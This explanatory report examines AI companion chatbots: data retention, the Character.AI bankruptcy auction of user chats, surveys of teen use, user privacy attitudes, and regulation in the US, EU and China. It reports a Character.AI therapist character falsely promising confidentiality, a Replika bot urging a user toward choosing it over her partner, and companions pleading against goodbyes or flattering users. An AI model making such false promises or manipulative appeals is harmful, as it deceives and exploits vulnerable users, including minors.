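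Courts can also override a company's promise to delete conversations. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including those users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September, but the court later ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The users had no part in the dispute, yet Anna's deleted message about her depression could have remained in storage because of it.

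Police access is usually more selective. In 2025, US federal investigators obtained a search warrant for data about one ChatGPT user whom they suspected of serious crimes. Of the romantic platforms, Grok and Replika list law enforcement as a possible recipient of data, and the Chinese platforms generally list government or regulatory bodies. None of the six explains in detail when it would share data or how often it does, and the overall volume of disclosure to the police is unknown.

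### Character.AI's chats for sale

The sale of intimate conversations was mostly a hypothetical danger until Character.AI went bankrupt. The company filed for protection from its creditors on 12 October 2026 and planned to sell or license all or most of its assets, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), a court notice it published on its blog.

The first offer for the platform was $10 million in cash. Hong (2026) confirms the figure from court filings in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, also agreed to take on some of Character.AI's liabilities. It had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that Character.AI asked the court to keep the identity of the bidder's backer confidential,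 but then named the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

The package included chats from more than 21 million US accounts, of which over 2.1 million belonged to minors. In some chats, users had discussed self-harm or suicidal thoughts with characters posing as therapists and physicians. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) adds that each chat was linked to the user's profile and IP address, and to a risk score if the company had flagged the user. These scores may well have served a protective purpose, but they also provide a ready-made list of the users whom the company considered a concern.

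Under the signed contract for Character.AI's sale, the bidder wanted a court order letting it receive chats and account data without anyone's further consent. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that Character.AI's privacy promises in the contract would expire when the sale closed, and that the buyer made none for the period afterward.

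A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected that Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." They also warned that the buyer could ignore deletion requests and resell the data. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company maintained that the same policy already permitted the transfer. Companies commonly distinguish between selling data and selling a business that holds data. A teenager who has read "we do not sell" is unlikely to expect that a newly formed company could acquire her conversations, even if the distinction is obvious to lawyers.

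The characters could be more reassuring about privacy than the policy. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a therapist character that consumer groups had tested: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Zhan and colleagues built a chatbot to make false promises of confidentiality for their disclosure experiment, but this commercial product made one without researchers designing it to do so. The company that stored the chats later put them up for auction. This is the clearest documented case of dishonest anthropomorphism that conceals what happens to data, although nobody has shown that Character.AI instructed the character to say it.

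Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. Character.ai puts the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives the cash part as $24.7 million. Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million, mainly to license some of Character.ai's intellectual property. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says that the new owner will keep the platform running and needs the chat histories so that users can continue with their characters, and that no accounts of users under 18 will transfer. The court still has to approve the sale, at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

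Leaving out minors' accounts meets one of the states' main demands. It may not protect children who gave a false age, or chats that adults wrote when they were minors, which the states also wanted to protect. The company's argument about continuity has some merit. A user who is attached to a character might be devastated to lose years of shared history, and deleting everything would protect her privacy but end the relationship. The obvious solution is to ask each user, but the contract was meant to avoid that step.

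The buyer is paying $32 million, or about $1.50 per US account, for the brand, the apps, the AI models and the chats together. Lawsuits and a hurried sale have probably pushed the price down, and the buyer is also taking on liabilities. Even so, bidders did not treat millions of people's secrets as highly valuable. The low price is little comfort to users, because it also makes their conversations cheap to acquire.

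### Data-gathering infrastructure

Critics sometimes call human-like chatbots "data-gathering infrastructure", and the description is accurate. These systems routinely collect intimate information, keep it for periods that the companies largely set themselves, and make it available for purposes other than replying to the user. Storing users' conversations was enough to turn them into an asset once Character.AI's money ran out, whether or not the company had planned to sell them when it launched.

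The phrase is misleading if it implies that the systems exist to gather data. Replika earns money from subscriptions, and the Italian investigation found no hidden trade in conversations. The product also has to send chats to a server to work. The phrase fits best where companies already use conversation data to help select advertisements, as Meta and OpenAI do. Neither company depends on romance or simulated need to obtain that data. ChatGPT's health data came largely from people who wanted advice, so removing its human-like cues would leave most of the infrastructure in place.

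The harms also depend on who is watching. Commercial profiling automatically sorts millions of people to sell them things, and its usual harms are manipulation, embarrassment and unfair treatment. State surveillance can lead to arrest or deportation. The documented American cases involve warrants and court orders, and a warrant for one suspect's account is very different from a government reading everyone's companion chats. The Chinese platforms' log-keeping duties and lists of official recipients create more room for routine access, but they do not prove that it takes place.

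The two kinds of surveillance are still connected, because a state can demand only what a company has kept. A ban on using chats for advertising would not stop them from being exposed through a warrant, a hack or a bankruptcy sale. Short storage periods would limit what could be exposed in all three cases, but they would also take away the long memory that many users value in a companion.

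## What users say about attachment and privacy

In interviews, many people who confide in chatbots say they know that the software does not care about them and that a company may keep what they write. They say they share anyway because the chatbot understands and helps them. These accounts weaken the idea that people over-share only when companies fool them, but they can't show how common such attitudes are.

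### How many people use AI companions

The most widely quoted figure is that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion. It comes from a nationally representative survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17, reported in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025). Robb and Mann wrote the report for Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns to ban these products for minors.

The figure depends on a broad definition. The survey described companions as "digital friends or characters" that you can talk to whenever you want, and it included ChatGPT and Claude if teenagers used them that way. A girl who once asked ChatGPT how to make up with her sister could reasonably have counted herself as a user. Robb told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may have confused companions with general chatbots. That seems likely, because Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges,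 Raising Mental Health Concerns* reports that only 64% of the 1,458 teenagers in a Pew survey had used any AI chatbot.

Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) described the 72% as teenagers who "use AI for companionship". But only 33% told Robb and Mann that they used companions for social interaction or relationships, a category that includes practising conversation. More, 46%, regarded companions as tools or programs.

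In a later survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media avoided the word "companion" and asked 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 what they used AI for. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or about a third of all the children surveyed. Far fewer would go to a chatbot first to discuss these things.

| What counts as companion use | Share | Who answered |
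|---|---|---|
| Ever used an AI companion, broadly defined | 72% | US teenagers, 2025 |
| Uses one at least a few times a month | 52% | US teenagers, 2025 |
| Uses one for social interaction or relationships | 33% | US teenagers, 2025 |
| Uses or sees one as a friend or best friend | 9% | US teenagers, 2025 |
| Would take feelings or personal problems to a chatbot first | 5% | US children aged 9–17, 2026 |

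The last figure is 5% on average but 16% among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, so this less happy group relies on chatbots more.

The China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed more than 8,500 minors in seven regions in the summer of 2025. According to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), over 60% had used AI, and over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. Zou's *Large number of Chinese students using AI tools, nationwide survey finds* (2026) adds that 46.4% would rather talk to AI than to people when upset.

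These percentages probably describe only minors who use AI, because Zou also reports that 71% use AI for homework, which is more than the share who seem to have used AI at all. If so, the 46.4% amounts to somewhat over a quarter of all the minors surveyed. That is still far above the American 5%, but the questions differed. Children in the American survey could choose a trusted adult, a friend or a chatbot, while the Chinese figure compares AI with people in general. A child who prefers talking to a chatbot over talking to people could still name a parent as the first person they would go to.

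### The comfort people describe

American teenagers say they use AI companions more for entertainment and curiosity than for relief from loneliness. When Robb and Mann let users choose up to three reasons, 30% picked entertainment and 28% curiosity, while fewer than 10% said companions made them feel less lonely. Two-thirds of all the teenagers found these conversations less satisfying than talking to friends, and 10% found them more satisfying.

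Adults who seek out chatbots for support describe more serious needs. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for their mental health. One, a transgender woman, had no friends, had been through bad experiences and lived far from most therapists. Another, a student, wanted a counsellor but could not afford one. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps, ten of whom mainly used Replika. One turned to her Replika when she did not want to burden her friends, and found it easier to confide in because a bot would not judge her.

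These people are the best judges of whether they feel comforted, but they are less able to judge whether the chatbot makes them less lonely over months, because they can't know how lonely they would have been without it. The month-long trials found better moods straight after a conversation but little lasting benefit. Interviews with current users also leave out those who tried a companion, found it hollow and deleted it. Even so, the trials provide little evidence about the woman in the countryside, whose realistic alternative may be talking to nobody outside her family.

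### Confiding without being fooled

Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, found that people can confide in a chatbot without believing that it cares about them. Critics often assume instead that users over-share because the chatbot acts as if it cares and they believe it, so they tell it what they would tell a friend. The study interviewed 21 American adults, all of whom used ChatGPT and had at some point felt that a chatbot was empathetic.

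The researchers sorted what participants meant by empathy into five parts:

- understanding someone's thoughts, situation or emotions
- resonating, or feeling emotions that match theirs
- caring, or feeling real concern for them
- expressing support
- helping, for example with practical advice

Most participants thought AI could not resonate or care, but they experienced the other three from chatbots. Almost all said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. One participant said a chatbot had worked out why he felt as he did without his having to explain, which made him more willing to tell it about his past. Another talked to a chatbot at length about her father's death, and it used what she had said earlier to explain why her feelings made sense.

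Users often get better answers when they give more details. Someone who wants advice about her marriage has a good reason to describe the arguments, just as she would to a lawyer she didn't consider a friend. The lack of real empathy made confiding easier for one participant, because he felt no embarrassment in front of a computer program. This agrees with the experiments in which people disclosed more when they believed no human was listening.

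The interviews do not show that human-like design is harmless. One participant said she would be less open about her trauma if a chatbot felt too robotic, and another said that an empathetic chatbot lowered his guard because it seemed more human. People may also respond to cues they believe have no effect on them. In the Stanford experiments of the 1990s, participants were polite to computers they knew were machines. Cao and colleagues therefore give good evidence that people can over-share without a false belief about the machine, but they can't show how much their participants would have told an equally helpful chatbot with a plainer style.

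The researchers recruited only people who had already perceived empathy from a chatbot, so "almost all" is not an estimate for chatbot users in general either. Participants also described past conversations from memory, and nobody compared their accounts with what they had typed.

### Mistakes about the company

Users who understand what a chatbot is can still be wrong about what happens to their data. Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 people, seven of whom believed that laws such as HIPAA, the American health privacy law, protected what they told a chatbot. HIPAA covers certain healthcare providers and their business partners, but usually not the companies that run chatbots. Seventeen participants had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used their conversations.

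Kwesi and colleagues argue that participants mistook human-like empathy for human-like accountability, but the participants they quote seem to have made more ordinary errors. One man reasoned that a chatbot with a database of research should also have access to laws like HIPAA. A woman who had signed confidentiality papers with therapists assumed that the terms she accepted for ChatGPT contained something similar. A chatbot that gave health advice without seeming human could cause the same confusion.

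One participant interviewed by Cao and colleagues made a clearer link to empathy. He said he would share more with a chatbot designed to be empathetic, such as Flourish, because he would expect its makers to prioritize security. Only a few participants made this connection, but it shows how a chatbot's warmth could mislead someone about the company that makes it, even if he has no illusions about the software.

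Knowing about the risks does not always lead people to act. In the 2026 survey of American children, 71% correctly said that chatbots might use what people tell them for training. Most participants in Cao and colleagues' study took no steps to protect their privacy. Eleven of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed also took none. Some of the eleven trusted the company, some thought precautions were pointless, and seven said relief now mattered more than possible harm later. Five hoped their conversations would help improve AI for other people.

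People may also forget what they know about privacy while they are typing. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students do everyday tasks on a copy of ChatGPT. The students showed little concern for privacy until the researchers added a panel that highlighted names, addresses and other sensitive details before a message was sent. They then did more to protect the information. This is weak evidence about AI companions, because the students were handling data supplied to them and all of them used the version with the panel second. Still, a warning about a particular detail gives people something to act on, unlike a reminder that they are talking to AI.

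### A confidant and a company at once

Users generally distinguish the companion they confide in from the company that runs it, and trust the companion more. Chiu and Foote explain this by distinguishing horizontal privacy, which concerns other individuals, from vertical privacy, which concerns institutions. A friend might repeat a secret to other friends, but a Replika has no contact with the user's social circle, so it seems safer. One participant saw "no risk at all" of her companion telling somebody. Another said he worried more about the company than the technology.

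Many participants shared their feelings but hid their identity. Four used false names, one used a separate email address, and several withheld photographs. One woman thought ordinary text was safe because nobody could trace it to her, whereas a company could recognise her face. The details of a long conversation can identify someone more easily than she assumed.

The teenage survey suggests that many people do not consider their feelings private data. Among the teenagers who had used companions, 33% had discussed something important or serious with one instead of a person, but only 24% said they had ever shared personal or private information. Allowing for those who did not answer, at least 7% must have had such a conversation but said they had shared nothing private. The question gave "secrets" as an example, along with real names and locations. Kwesi and colleagues call this "intangible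 vulnerability", meaning that people undervalue emotional disclosures compared with something like a credit card number.

Some comments from Chiu and Foote's participants support the critics. One participant was more careful with ChatGPT, which he called a "very intelligent box", than with his companion, which felt more like a person. Another was happy for her companion to share their conversations with "whatever tech family she feels comfortable with", as if it were the companion's choice, not the company's, who saw the data. Olof-Ors and Smit predicted this effect when they argued that a persona hides the company behind it, but most participants were still aware of the company.

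Several participants worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it collecting too much. They saw those conversations as the basis of the relationship. Automatic deletion, which a few of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed wanted, would cause the loss these users fear most.

### How privacy worries change

Azam, Karim and Das (2026), in *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion*, studied 2,909 posts from 79 Reddit forums about companion and romantic chatbots. They found the posts by searching for words such as "privacy" and "delete account", so the posts show what worried users object to but not how many users worry.

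At first, people objected to demands that seemed excessive for the activity. One asked why anyone should hand over an ID or a selfie "just to talk to imaginary characters". Once they were having intimate conversations with a companion, they saw the chats as something like a diary and objected to companies training models on them. One user wrote that a roleplay was "MY story". Others could not tell what privacy icons and policies meant, and took their confusion as a sign that someone was watching.

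Users also had problems when they tried to leave. One cleared and archived a chat but kept getting notifications from the bot trying to restart the conversation. Another found that a companion had saved memories about her social anxiety and the effects of a traumatic experience. She asked it to delete everything, thought it showed little empathy, and closed her account.

For some of these users, intimacy made surveillance more noticeable. One compared stored memories to "having surveillance in my home when I am talking to my friends", so friendship does not always make people forget the company. However, Azam and colleagues pieced the sequence together from different people's posts and did not follow anyone over time. They cite an interview study of romantic users that also found that concerns changed as relationships moved from exploration to intimacy and then ended.

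### Replika's change in 2023

The best-known case of users' attachment began in February 2023, when Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika. Chatbots that had acted as affectionate partners began to deflect sexual advances, and many users felt that someone they loved had rejected them or become a different person. Some described grief, and moderators of a large Replika forum posted suicide-prevention resources. In late March, Luka let users who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

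This is strong evidence that some users were attached. They had chosen to use the chatbot rather than being asked to for a study, and some had spent months or years with the same companion. The product kept its name, face and chat window, so they mainly mourned the way it had behaved towards them. But some of the anger wasn't grief, because erotic role-play was a paid feature and customers can be furious about losing something they bought without loving it. The forums also attracted the most upset users, so they can't show what share of all users grieved.

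Olof-Ors and Smit take this anger as a sign that attached users will resist regulation. Italy's data protection authority had acted against Replika around the same time, but the company made the change, and it affected users far beyond Italy. A law that required notice, or a right to keep the old version, would have addressed much of the users' complaint.

Later accounts suggest that users object to some rules and want others. Reddit users who resented age checks, a safety measure, often said they objected to losing privacy by handing over an ID. One described himself as "very addicted" but said he would leave if the platform demanded an ID. Users in the same forums wanted to be able to opt out of training and to know which employees could read their chats. In the other interviews, one person wanted companies to be required to disclose what they sell to third parties, and another wanted heavy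 penalties for data breaches.

None of these studies asked a representative group of companion users which laws they would support. Users' comments suggest that their support would depend on what a law took away. A ban on selling their conversations would not change the companion, but a rule that suddenly made it colder could cause the kind of loss users felt in February 2023.

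## Laws and enforcement against deceptive human-like design

Lawmakers first required companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Newer laws also restrict how chatbots express affection, what they remember and how long children can talk to them. These restrictions address human-like design more directly than disclosure does, but most protect only minors, and the strictest have not yet taken effect.

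| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | All users, with extra duties towards known minors |
| California SB 1119 | Signed 10 September 2026; most duties start 1 July 2027 | Minors |
| New York's 2025 companion law | In force | All users |
| New York S9051B | Signed 28 October 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Minors, and adults whose age the company has not checked |
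| China's rules on human-like AI services | In force since 15 July 2026 | All users, with extra protection for minors |
| EU AI Act, Articles 5 and 50 | Start dates of February 2025 (Article 5) and August 2026 (Article 50) | All users |
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposed 17 September 2026 | Minors |

Twelve US states had passed companion chatbot laws by the start of September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. S9051B is New York's second such law, so it does not add to the number of states.

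Most of the twelve laws cover only chatbots that have human-like features and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. Five states (Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) cover any bot that simulates human conversation. The wider definition fits the evidence better, since many people who want comfort go to ChatGPT rather than Replika. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found no meaningful policy distinction between "AI companions" and chatbots that people use for companionship, because the risks come from the underlying models and their design. But a wide definition also covers homework helpers and coding assistants, which is why New York's new law has so many critics.

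### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

All twelve state laws require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI. Some require the notice only at the start, while others require companies to repeat it. New York's 2025 law requires them to repeat the notice at least every three hours during a long conversation. Washington also requires companies to stop their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, while several other states require this only for minors.

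California's governor signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). The law requires companies to give clear notice that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI, and every three hours it must repeat this and suggest a break.

California's newer law, SB 1119, may interrupt that protection. Its text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors without setting a later date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, but most of SB 1119's replacement duties start on 1 July 2027. Unless another law requires it, companion apps would not have to remind minors to take a break during the first half of 2027. The general notice and the suicide protocol would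 remain.

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design conversational systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person in the circumstances. The exception is sensible for a product marketed as an AI girlfriend, but because of it, Article 50 may require very little of the apps that worry critics most.

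A notice that an AI wrote a reply can make a difference to people who did not know, since they may then feel less understood. It would probably add little for someone who has downloaded Replika and customized its appearance, because they already know it is an AI. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, a warm chatbot increased attachment even though participants knew from the start that it was software. The trial did not test reminders, so frequent ones might still help.

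A notice that they are talking to an AI may even encourage people to confide, if they take it to mean that nobody will read the conversation. It would be more useful to tell users things they have probably overlooked, such as that the company stores the conversation and its staff may read it. In a small experiment by Hadi Nezhad and colleagues, students protected more information once a panel flagged sensitive details as they typed, which gives some reason to expect that this would work. A company could test it by randomly giving existing users no notice, a notice about AI or a notice about data, and comparing what they then write.

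The case for disclosure rules is stronger when a chatbot claims to be something specific that it is not, because the resulting false belief is easy to identify and correct. A user who knows she is talking to software may still believe it meets professional standards. Several of the twelve laws prohibit companies from letting a chatbot present itself as a mental health professional, and at least eight other state laws deal only with mental health bots. Colorado's law also covers other professions, including dietitians and attorneys. Such rules could apply to the Character.AI "therapist" that promised confidentiality.

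### Limits on simulated affection

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) has the strictest limits. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human, is alive, feels emotions or has a personal or professional relationship with them. The law also prohibits flattery, emotional appeals, personal opinions and unprompted questions about the user's feelings. Other provisions deal with sexual material, encouragement of self-harm or secrecy, and replies that put engagement ahead of safety. The attorney general can add to the list of prohibited features by regulation.

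The law covers any generative AI system that converses and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", whether or not the company designs or markets it as a friend. It exempts customer service systems, tools used inside a business, and research or technical tools that can't respond on other subjects. ChatGPT responds on nearly every subject, so it would not qualify.

Some of these bans cover harmless behaviour. An AI history tutor that answers in character as Julius Caesar would be presenting itself as human. If a pupil asks which of her poems is better, "I prefer the second" is a personal opinion, but "the second has a clearer image" probably isn't. Companies can avoid many violations by rewording replies like this, and the pupil loses little.

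Flattery and encouragement are harder to separate. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, in which a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This might be exactly what a frightened child needs to hear, but it also implies a feeling and a relationship. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the group, told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broadly worded or undefined (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

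This vagueness could be expensive for companies, because New York can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The law applies to features that produce a prohibited reply "at any point" in an interaction, but it does not make clear whether a single reply counts as a violation. Suppose it does, and a company sends a million replies a day to minors in New York. If its model flattered them in one reply out of 10,000, the company would commit 100 violations a day and face up to $2.5 million in daily penalties. A court is unlikely to impose the maximum every time, but a cautious company might decide not to serve minors at all.

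California's SB 1119 is more forgiving. It requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to prevent a list of behaviours towards children, so a company that has tested and adjusted its chatbot has a defence when a bad reply slips through. The list is close to what researchers have found in products. It includes:

- claiming to be sentient, conscious, human or capable of emotion
- simulating romantic interest
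- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- asking for purchases as a way to maintain the relationship
- praise or flattery out of proportion to the context

The rule on breaks would cover many of the pleas that De Freitas and colleagues recorded when users said goodbye, and the rule on purchases would cover a companion that asks for gifts to keep a relationship going.

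SB 1119 also requires companies to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot, and to submit to independent audits from 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. This probably excludes nearly all dedicated companion apps, so the first audits will mostly cover general chatbots from large companies. The exemption spares small firms a heavy cost, but apps such as PolyBuzz and Talkie have had the worst results in audits by outside researchers.

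Connecticut bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of specified harmful interactions. Taken literally, this test is hard to meet, because almost any language model is capable of flattering someone.

Companies can meet at least the simpler requirements, since the models tested in *DarkBench+* rarely posed as people. Stopping a chatbot from acting like a friend is a larger change, because the same models often encouraged a sense of friendship.

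### What protects adults

The limits on affection in New York's and California's new laws no longer apply once a company has established that a user is an adult. Yet most of the people who grieved for their Replika partners in 2023 were presumably adults, since the company officially excluded minors. Adults can reasonably claim the right to choose a simulated romance, but it is less clear why a company should be free to program the simulated partner to beg them not to cancel.

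Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three conditions hold. The technique must aim to distort or actually distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

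Few companion apps would clearly fail this test. Replika's chatbot exploited a weakness when it asked a simulated user with post-traumatic stress whether choosing it over her partner "could lead to something better", but a regulator would have to show that such replies change decisions and cause significant harm. Loneliness is not a listed weakness, although it may accompany one that is. The word "purposefully" also makes a violation harder to prove when a chatbot's plea comes out of training and nobody wrote it.

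Critics doubt that the Act does enough about chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety* criticises it for leaving many chatbots with only basic transparency duties. The article also quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, as pointing out that Article 5's ban on purposeful manipulation applies to all AI systems. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls the Act's safeguards against manipulation and dependency "feeble". Negreiro and Anaç, writing for the European Parliament's research service in May 2026, noted that the EU had no legal framework specifically for AI companions.

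### Whether a provider can predict dependence

The European Commission proposed such rules on 17 September 2026. Its KIDS Act ("Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy") mainly restricts children's access to social media, according to the Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, but Article 14 covers AI companions and general chatbots. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, so it is not yet binding.

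Article 14 would stop companies from making a chatbot imitate a personal relationship if the design is "likely to create emotional dependencies". Companies would have to assess the risks before release, and all but the smallest would have to keep monitoring those risks afterwards. A chatbot built into a social network or game could not switch on automatically, and companies would have to give minors an easy way to opt out.

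The wording leaves companies to decide when attachment becomes dependence. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells her it missed her and invites her back whenever she feels misunderstood. No single message looks harmful, but over several months she might come to rely on the chatbot instead of other people. A 10-year-old and a 17-year-old might respond differently to the same design.

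In Kirk and colleagues' trial, users' attachment rose with the model's warmth up to a moderate level. Developers can measure warmth before release, so a company that made its chatbot warmer within that range could expect users to become more attached on average. It could not conclude that they would become dependent, because dependence requires harm or the loss of other support. The trial found no such harm on average, though it tested only adults who volunteered.

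Predicting what will happen to a particular child is harder still. The children most at risk may be a small minority who don't show up in averages, and they may use the product in ways that no tester thought of. Short automated tests can't show whether a child will become dependent, because they measure only what the chatbot writes, and dependence develops over time. A trial that gave children a chatbot designed to create dependence would be unethical.

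The best evidence would come from the companies' own records after release. A company can see who talks to its chatbot for four hours every night, who returns after trying to delete an account, and whether changing the chatbot's tone affects either behaviour. That makes the monitoring duty more valuable than the initial assessment, although it also gives the company a reason to study children's behaviour closely. Regulators could reasonably judge providers by whether they looked for warning signs and acted on them, rather than by whether they foresaw every case.

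Legislators can also ban particular behaviours, as New York and California have done. Enforcing a rule against telling a child "I love you" does not require anyone to predict dependence. However, a company can comply with every ban and still build a product that children can't stop using. Roeingh points out that consistently empathetic and agreeable replies can feel like a relationship even if the chatbot never calls itself a friend, and that such replies often come from training, which Article 14 does not expressly address.

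### Limits on memory and data

New York, California and the European Commission have each tried to restrict a chatbot's memory of minors.

| Rule | What the chatbot may not use | Exception for safety | Can anyone turn memory on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York S9051B | Personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | None in the text | No |
| California SB 1119 | Earlier conversations | Yes | A parent; from age 16, the company too, if it adds safeguards |
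| KIDS Act proposal | Information from earlier interactions | Yes | Presumably, since the limit applies by default |

The European proposal limits lasting memory because, as Roeingh explains, it lets a system accumulate sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns over time. Both concerns are reasonable. ChatGPT's memory, for example, tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnoses. But the rules may reduce attachment less than legislators hope, because memory had no detectable effect on how much people liked the chatbot in the month-long trial.

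Forgetting can also be dangerous. Suppose a fifteen-year-old tells a chatbot that she has thought about killing herself, and the next afternoon asks for help with a goodbye letter to her friends. A chatbot that remembered the first conversation would have good reason to ask whether she was safe. Without that memory, the request might look as if she were just moving to another city.

The Commission's proposal and California's law both make exceptions for information needed to keep a child safe, so the company could use the earlier conversation. New York's text has no such exception, and because nineteen hours have passed, the company would seem to break the law if its chatbot used what she had said. Gently asking how she was feeling might also count as an unprompted question about her emotions.

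The company could argue that another New York law requires it to act. The 2025 statute, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, prohibits offering a companion without a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts, and S9051B states that it does not supersede that law. But the 2025 law is about detecting what users express, and it does not clearly entitle a company to retain a user's disclosure until the next day. Companies shouldn't have to guess which statute will prevail when a child's life is at stake, and an explicit exception would remove the doubt.

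Brinsa retells a less dramatic example of the same problem, also from the Future of Privacy Forum. A child tells a chatbot about his peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. New York's law might bar the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn him.

A better design would separate safety information from the information a chatbot uses to seem close to the user. The system could keep a brief record that a user had mentioned suicide or a serious allergy, and consult it only when a later message raised the same risk. The chatbot's character could not mention the record as proof of friendship. A sensitive record would still be on the company's server, so the company would need to restrict access to it and delete it after a fixed time.

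New York's rule also does little about surveillance, because it restricts how the chatbot uses personal information but not whether the company stores it. A company can keep a child's confession for years as long as the chatbot doesn't bring it up, leaving it exposed to hackers, warrants and bankruptcy sales.

California's SB 1119 deals with data more directly. Companies may not sell personal information that a chatbot collects from a child, and may use it only for purposes the law lists, such as providing the service and protecting safety. They may not use personal information from a child's conversations to target advertising. They may still show advertisements based on the child's age, rough location or device, or on a product interest the child expresses during the session. A girl who asks about running shoes could see an advertisement for them, but the company could not add her interest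 to a profile.

The law doesn't define "sell", so a company that transferred chats along with its whole business could argue that it had not sold them. The state could also object under the limit on sharing data.

China's rules also give users rights over what they write to a chatbot. A December 2025 draft from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, would have let both adults and children delete their chat histories. It also would have required companies to get separate consent before training models on users' conversations or giving them to third parties. Such rules address commercial use better than an AI notice does, but they do not protect users from the Chinese state, which can demand data that companies keep.

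### Breaks and crisis measures

China requires providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. SB 243 requires a similar reminder every three hours for users known to be minors. Users can continue after either reminder.

California will go further from July 2027, when a child's session with a companion chatbot may last no longer than one hour by default, and her total time with one company's chatbots may not exceed two hours a day. Push notifications must be off. Only a parent can change these settings, so they stay in place if no parent has linked an account. A child can get around the daily limit by switching to another company's chatbot, but she at least has to leave the companion she is attached to.

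Some evidence that using chatbots less helps comes from the experiment in which regular ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants and became less lonely. But the participants were adults, and the experiment blocked their access, so it supports California's hard limit better than a reminder that users can dismiss with one tap. Any companion company could cheaply test whether such reminders work by showing them to half its users.

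Crisis rules have the broadest support. All twelve state laws require companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves, and to refer those users to help. Several extend this to eating disorders or violence towards others. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require companies to respond more strongly when signs of crisis are severe or keep returning, which partly addresses the case of a child who ignores the hotline number and comes back the next night. Oregon also requires companies to draw on the best clinical practice.

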